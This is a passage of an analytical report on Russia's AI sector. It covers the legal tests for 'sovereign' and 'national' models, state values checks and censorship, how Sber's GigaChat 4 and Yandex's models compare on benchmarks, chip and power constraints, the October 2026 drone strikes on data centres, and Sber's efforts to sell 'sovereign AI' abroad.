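Sber narrowly passes the ownership test, because the state holds 50% of its shares plus one. Whether Yandex passes is less certain, because no investor in the fund that bought it in 2024 held a majority. The government would have to count several owners together, leaving out any shareholder with a second citizenship. Firm.One's summary indicates that joint control can be enough, at least when the owners act through other companies.

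Both companies should easily pass the data centre test when they run the models themselves, since both have data centres in Russia. It is less clear how the test applies to copies of open models that run elsewhere. None of the listed tests concerns where the chips come from.

Whether a model is sovereign or national depends on whether its developer can reproduce its training in full. Yandex can repeat the training it added to Alice AI LLM, but it cannot repeat Alibaba's original training of Qwen3 without Alibaba's data and methods. Alice AI LLM can still be national because Alibaba released Qwen3 under an open licence. Yandex has strong evidence that it can reproduce all the training of AliceAI-Foundation. It compared candidate designs by training each from scratch on two trillion tokens, and its report describes how it collected and prepared the data.

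Sber's case depends on how strictly the government interprets "fully reproduce". The training data for the GigaChat 3 generation included about 5.5 trillion tokens of synthetic (computer-generated) text. The model card for version 3.1 does not name the models that generated this text. If some of them were foreign, Sber could still repeat the training from a saved copy of the text, but it might not be able to generate the text again. A strict reading could therefore be a problem even for a company that trained all its own weights.

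Before the bill reached parliament, an IT industry source told RBC that Sber's model met the criteria for a sovereign model and Yandex's met those for a national one. The evidence on the two flagship models supports this, and also shows why critics can say that nearly all Russian models are built on foreign ones. Tests reported by bne traced Alice AI and models from T-Bank, the telecoms company MTS and the online retailer Wildberries to Qwen. The criticism was fair in July, but Yandex's September releases weakened it because they gave Russia a second large developer with its own weights.

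### Values checks and refusals

Every sovereign or national model must also pass a state check of its values. Grigorenko said that models must fully comply with Russian law and traditional values, and that the law's drafters wanted to give Russian AI "its own color". The Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell 'sovereign AI' abroad* points out that the law does not list forbidden questions or required answers. The American think tank expects developers to be more cautious than the law requires, for instance by refusing requests, leaving out disputed information or using official terms for the war in Ukraine. The check has not begun, but the prediction is plausible because a company could lose its status over a politically unwelcome answer and is unlikely to lose it over a refusal.

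Both companies' models already refused many questions before the law existed. The Atlantic Council cites a 2025 study that found high levels of "hard censorship" in GigaChat and YandexGPT, meaning they declined to answer rather than give biased or incomplete replies. The think tank gives no refusal rates, and the study predates Sber's current flagship, GigaChat 3.5.

Some officials want AI models to block more. In April 2026 Alexander Shoitov, a deputy minister at the digital development ministry, which drafted the law, said AI should have mechanisms to censor both users' questions and models' answers. The values check would thus give the Russian state the kind of influence over people's views that Putin fears from foreign developers.

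Developers can restrict a model's answers in two main ways. They can train it to refuse, usually after its main training on text. For GigaChat, professional trainers judge sample replies on accuracy, safety and other criteria, and the open 20-billion-parameter model learned from about 250,000 examples at this stage. Developers can also put filters around a finished model, as Shoitov proposes. Downloaded weights don't include these filters, and anyone with enough computing power can retrain an open model to refuse less. A values check on GigaChat or AliceAI-Foundation would therefore affect the services that Sber and Yandex run themselves much more than copies that other people have changed.

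## What the models can do, what they depend on and who is asked to buy them

### GigaChat 4 against its rivals

Sber released GigaChat 4 at AI Journey on 26 November 2026, replacing GigaChat 3.5 Ultra as its flagship. The new model has 708 billion parameters, about 41 billion of them active at a time. It can take in about a million tokens at once, four times as many as its predecessor, and Sber raised the planned amount of training text from about 11 trillion tokens to 20 trillion, according to Alexander Antipov (2026), in *Sber Releases an AI Monster with 708 Billion Parameters*. Sber designed GigaChat 4 to work as an agent that plans a task, runs programs, checks the results and corrects its mistakes, for several hours if necessary.

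Sber compared the model with Chinese rivals and France's Mistral Large 4, but not with any American model. It also left out the strongest open-weight models, such as Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8, as Hamza Faisal (2026) points out in *Russia's Sber Releases GigaChat 4*. All the scores come from Sber's technical report, and two days after the release no outside evaluator had tested the model. The table shows three of the results against DeepSeek 4.1.

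| Test | Task | GigaChat 4 | DeepSeek 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Completing jobs by typing commands | 71.26% | 61.80% |
| DeepSWE | Long software projects | 35.40% | 74.34% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Difficult academic questions | 23.91% | 43.42% |

GigaChat 4 also scored 80.89% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can repair real software bugs. It seems good at self-contained programming tasks, but it scored only about half as high as DeepSeek on long projects and specialist knowledge. The DeepSWE result is awkward for Sber because long, independent work is the new model's main selling point.

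How Sber sets up a test can change a score a lot. Its July model card for *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* listed 42.6% on SWE-bench Verified, but the November report lists 64.70% for the same model. The July figure was for a version that answers without a long stage of reasoning, and the November figure may be for a reasoning version. GigaChat 4's improvement looks more than twice as large when measured against the July figure instead of the November one.

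Sber's scores have raised doubts before. Jack Clark (2025), in *Import AI 417*, found the open GigaChat models of the time well behind Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. He thought the closed versions' scores were suspiciously high, since one coding result rose from 0.378 for the open models to about 0.87 for the closed ones.

Sber's strongest claim for its models is their performance in Russian. In January 2025 American models still outperformed Russian ones in Russian, Ben Dubow (2025) wrote in The Moscow Times. Sber now scores GigaChat 4 at 86 for Russian-language dialogue and Qwen 3.5 at 82, according to the ITWeb press release *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* (2026). On MERA, a set of Russian-language tests hosted by the AI Alliance, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra scored 67.3 and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 61.7. But Sber's older GigaChat 3.1 Ultra scored higher than both, at 71.2, so MERA scores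 do not closely track general ability.

There is much less evidence for Yandex. In the company's internal tests, YandexGPT 5.1 Pro matched leading commercial models on more than 60% of tasks specific to Russian, according to *The Vanished Great Power* (2026), a column on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. The column does not name those models. Yandex has since introduced Alice AI LLM as its flagship.

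### How far behind?

Sber executives' estimates of how far Russian models lag behind foreign ones range from one month to a year. The news site Life.ru reported that German Gref said in September 2026 that Russian models were about half a year behind Chinese ones and that the gap might persist. In October Anton Frolov, the senior vice-president in charge of generative AI, put the lag at about six months behind Chinese models and perhaps twelve behind the best American ones. He told Vesti that this was "not fatal". Later that month Dmitry Solntsev, who runs the bank's Siberian division, said GigaChat was only about a month behind the latest DeepSeek, down from a year at the start (Vek's *GigaChat Is Only a Month Behind DeepSeek* (2026)).

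Frolov's figure for China fits Sber's own data best. On the July model card, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra averaged 60.1 across fifteen tests, while DeepSeek V3.2, released about seven months earlier, averaged 61.0. GigaChat 4 may have narrowed the gap, but Solntsev's figure of one month is hard to reconcile with the DeepSWE result.

The lag behind American models is harder to check. Sber's model card includes tests in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of OpenAI's GPT-5, which was almost a year old by then. GigaChat 3.5 Ultra scored 69.5 on a Russian version, where a score above 50 normally means that the judge preferred its answers. Beating a year-old American model at conversation is consistent with a twelve-month lag, but the lag could be longer in research or programming.

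In late May 2026, Putin said Russia was one of only three countries able to develop their own AI models (Gleb Bryanski and Elena Fabrichnaya, Reuters, *Russia's Sberbank offers AI model to Global South states*). Yet in Sber's own comparison, a French model scored 77.78% on Terminal-Bench, more than six percentage points above GigaChat 4.

### Use in Russia

Yandex has the larger consumer audience. Its browser, which includes the Alice AI assistant, had 71 million monthly users in a 2026 ranking by the American investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to the Huxiu column. That put it among the world's ten most popular mobile AI apps. The figure counts everyone who opens the browser, though many may never use Alice. GigaChat appeared for the first time on the firm's separate list of websites.

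Business use is growing quickly from a low base. bne IntelliNews reported that Russian companies' use of cloud graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) rose by 507% in the year to the first half of 2026. It put the Russian market for AI software at 25 billion roubles ($318 million) in 2025. Steady growth towards the national strategy's target would have given about 22 billion, so Russia is slightly ahead of schedule if the target and the market estimate cover the same sales, though they may well not.

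GigaChat has had little visible reach abroad. Kiselev calls it a niche product for a mainly Russian and largely state market. Hugging Face counted 1,308 downloads of the main version of GigaChat 3.5 Ultra in one month, though few people own computers that can run such a large model.

### Money and chips

Sber spends about $1 billion a year on AI. Experts cited by Vedomosti put the cost of developing its new flagship model at 4 to 6 billion roubles (roughly $50 million to $75 million), so money is probably not the main constraint on building a single model. Frolov blames the lag mainly on limited access to advanced chips, which he says the Americans have effectively monopolised.

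Frolov also says that Sber does some things a hundred times more cheaply, but he gives no accounts or comparison to support the figure. He acknowledges that part of the saving comes from being behind. Sber can study what worked elsewhere and skip the failed experiments. For example, GigaChat 4 handles long texts with DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a published method that picks out the most relevant earlier passages instead of going through all of them each time. If Sber caught up with the leaders, it would have to pay for more failed experiments of its own.

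Russia's imports of GPUs and other AI chips were 84% lower in 2024 than before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by the Atlantic Council. The figure misses some shipments through third countries, so the true fall was probably smaller. Kontur, a Ukrainian group, studied 106 Russian AI companies and found that they still depended on imported semiconductors and that most were not under sanctions (*Russia's AI industry fuels the war*).

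Sber and Yandex built their best-known supercomputers before the sanctions tightened, mostly with Nvidia's V100 and A100 chips. The fastest, Yandex's Chervonenkis, has since dropped out of the world's top hundred, Huxiu reports. But Sber almost certainly has access to newer hardware. According to its model card, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra was trained entirely in FP8, a format that stores each number in eight bits to save memory and time. The V100 and A100 cannot do FP8 arithmetic directly, and the H100, Nvidia's first data-centre chip that can, reached customers after the invasion. Sber may have bought such chips through intermediaries or rented them abroad.

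During Putin's visit to China in May 2026, Gref discussed buying Chinese chips to power GigaChat, Bryanski and Fabrichnaya reported. Huxiu identifies the chip as Huawei's Ascend 950PR and expects a long wait, because production is limited and Chinese technology companies have placed large orders.

Even if the chips arrive, Sber would have to move its software to them. Developers normally program Nvidia chips through CUDA, Nvidia's software, and many of the fast routines that train and run language models rely on it. To use another company's chips, engineers must replace those routines and check that long training runs stay stable. Sber's Alexander Vedyakhin told Reuters that CUDA had become the industry standard and that any alternative would struggle to set a new one. Running a finished model on Huawei chips would be easier than training one, and would free Nvidia chips for training.

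Russian-made chips are further off. Sber paid 27 billion roubles for 41.9% of the electronics group Element, at least four times the estimated cost of its new flagship. Russian plants can reliably make chips only at the 90-to-180-nanometre scale, according to Huxiu, and Russia hopes to reach 65 and then 28 nanometres between 2027 and 2030. Smaller numbers generally mean faster and more efficient chips, and Nvidia's H100 is a 4-nanometre design. Element could help Sber with simpler electronics, but it cannot replace Nvidia or Huawei this decade.

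### Electricity and staff

Data centres also struggle to get enough electricity. In November 2026 the Energy Ministry proposed a "take or pay" rule for them from 2027, Vedomosti reported. Under such rules customers generally pay for the power they reserve whether or not they use it. The rule would discourage companies from reserving capacity they don't need, but would also make it riskier to build a data centre before its chips arrive.

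The shortage of skilled people will take longer to fix. Russia spent 0.94% of its GDP on research and development in 2023, against 2.6% in China. The Atlantic Council adds that emigration and cuts to civilian research since 2022 have weakened Russian science further. Specialists who stay could earn several times as much in Silicon Valley, often with shares in a fast-growing company. Annita Niaka writes in *Russia Dreams of the AI of the Future but Stumbles over Shortages* (2026) that high military spending adds to the strain. But Frolov considers Sber's team competitive with the best research groups in the world.

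### The drone strikes of October 2026

In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit Sber and Yandex data centres that accounted for about 11% of Russia's data-centre capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). By 11 November the companies had restored most services, but the newspaper Kommersant reported that full repairs could take up to six months. Yandex said it had recovered about 97% of the cloud customers' data affected by the strikes and permanently lost the remaining 3%.

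The 11% likewise covers data centres of every kind, so it does not measure how much AI computing Russia lost. The damage still shows the risk of relying on two companies. They train the country's main language models and rent computers to other businesses, so an attack on a few buildings can disrupt both kinds of work. If the strikes destroyed advanced chips, sanctions will make them slow and expensive to replace.

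Large companies also have an advantage because they can move work between sites, which may help explain why most services were back within weeks. A country would not necessarily protect many small data centres better. The models are hard to destroy because Sber and Yandex have published weights that anyone can copy, but computing power and customers' private data are much more vulnerable.

Under the AI law's data-centre rule, a company cannot keep a working backup of a sovereign or national model abroad, out of reach of drones, so the company can only spread the risk within Russia.

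### Selling sovereign AI abroad

Sber is offering "sovereign AI" to countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania that want their own systems but cannot afford to build them. In June 2026, before the St. Petersburg economic forum, Vedyakhin promised in comments to Reuters that the models would be trained on local content and match a buyer's values. He admitted that at first they would be "slower and not as smart as Anthropic, Grok, or DeepSeek". A month later, at an AI conference in Shanghai, he said of Russia's technology, "We are not playing catch-up" (AI Alliance, *More Than Just a Prototype*, 2026). His June assessment is closer to what Gref and Frolov said in the autumn.

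Vedyakhin also told Reuters that models had reached a "saturation point" in size and that customers needed compact, specialised ones. A model that assesses loan applications, for instance, doesn't have to be able to quote poetry. This is sensible advice for a country with few chips, but in Sber's November release the flagship grew by nearly two thirds. Anyone may use, change and sell it under the permissive MIT licence, but Sber's example set-up for the more compact version needs sixteen H100s. The smaller GigaChat 4, with 37 billion parameters, can run on a single H100, but its free licence covers only personal, non-commercial use, Faisal notes. A ministry or bank that wanted to use the smaller model would need an agreement with Sber, which is under US blocking sanctions.

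The Atlantic Council objects that buyers may exchange one dependence for another. The AI law leaves open whether a foreign government would get a copy of the model that it can run and change, or only access to a service in Russia. If it only had access, its data could be subject to Russian surveillance law, and the provider could control updates and filters or end the service. The think tank also warns that authoritarian buyers could use the systems for their own censorship and surveillance.

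Sber answers its critics by pointing to openness and self-reliance. Customers can install GigaChat 4 on their own servers and develop it further, according to an ITWeb press release issued in Johannesburg. That is a good answer to the fear of being cut off. Vedyakhin also says the Alliance's members have built their models as "a sovereign stack, independent of external suppliers" (the AI Alliance's *Alexander Vedyakhin commented on the potential risks* (2026)). This is wrong about hardware, since Gref has sought Chinese chips, and Yandex's flagship model started from Chinese weights. Frolov has also called openness an important means of influence on the world market, which is close to what the critics fear.

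Free Chinese models are a more immediate problem for Sber. A government that can run GigaChat 4 can also run an open model from DeepSeek or Alibaba, and would often get better results. Sber therefore has to compete on price, technical help, local languages and political ties.

Vedyakhin spoke of significant demand but named no customer or signed contract in the Reuters interview. The most concrete foreign project he mentioned in Shanghai was Yandex's plan to build its Alice assistant into Chinese-brand cars.
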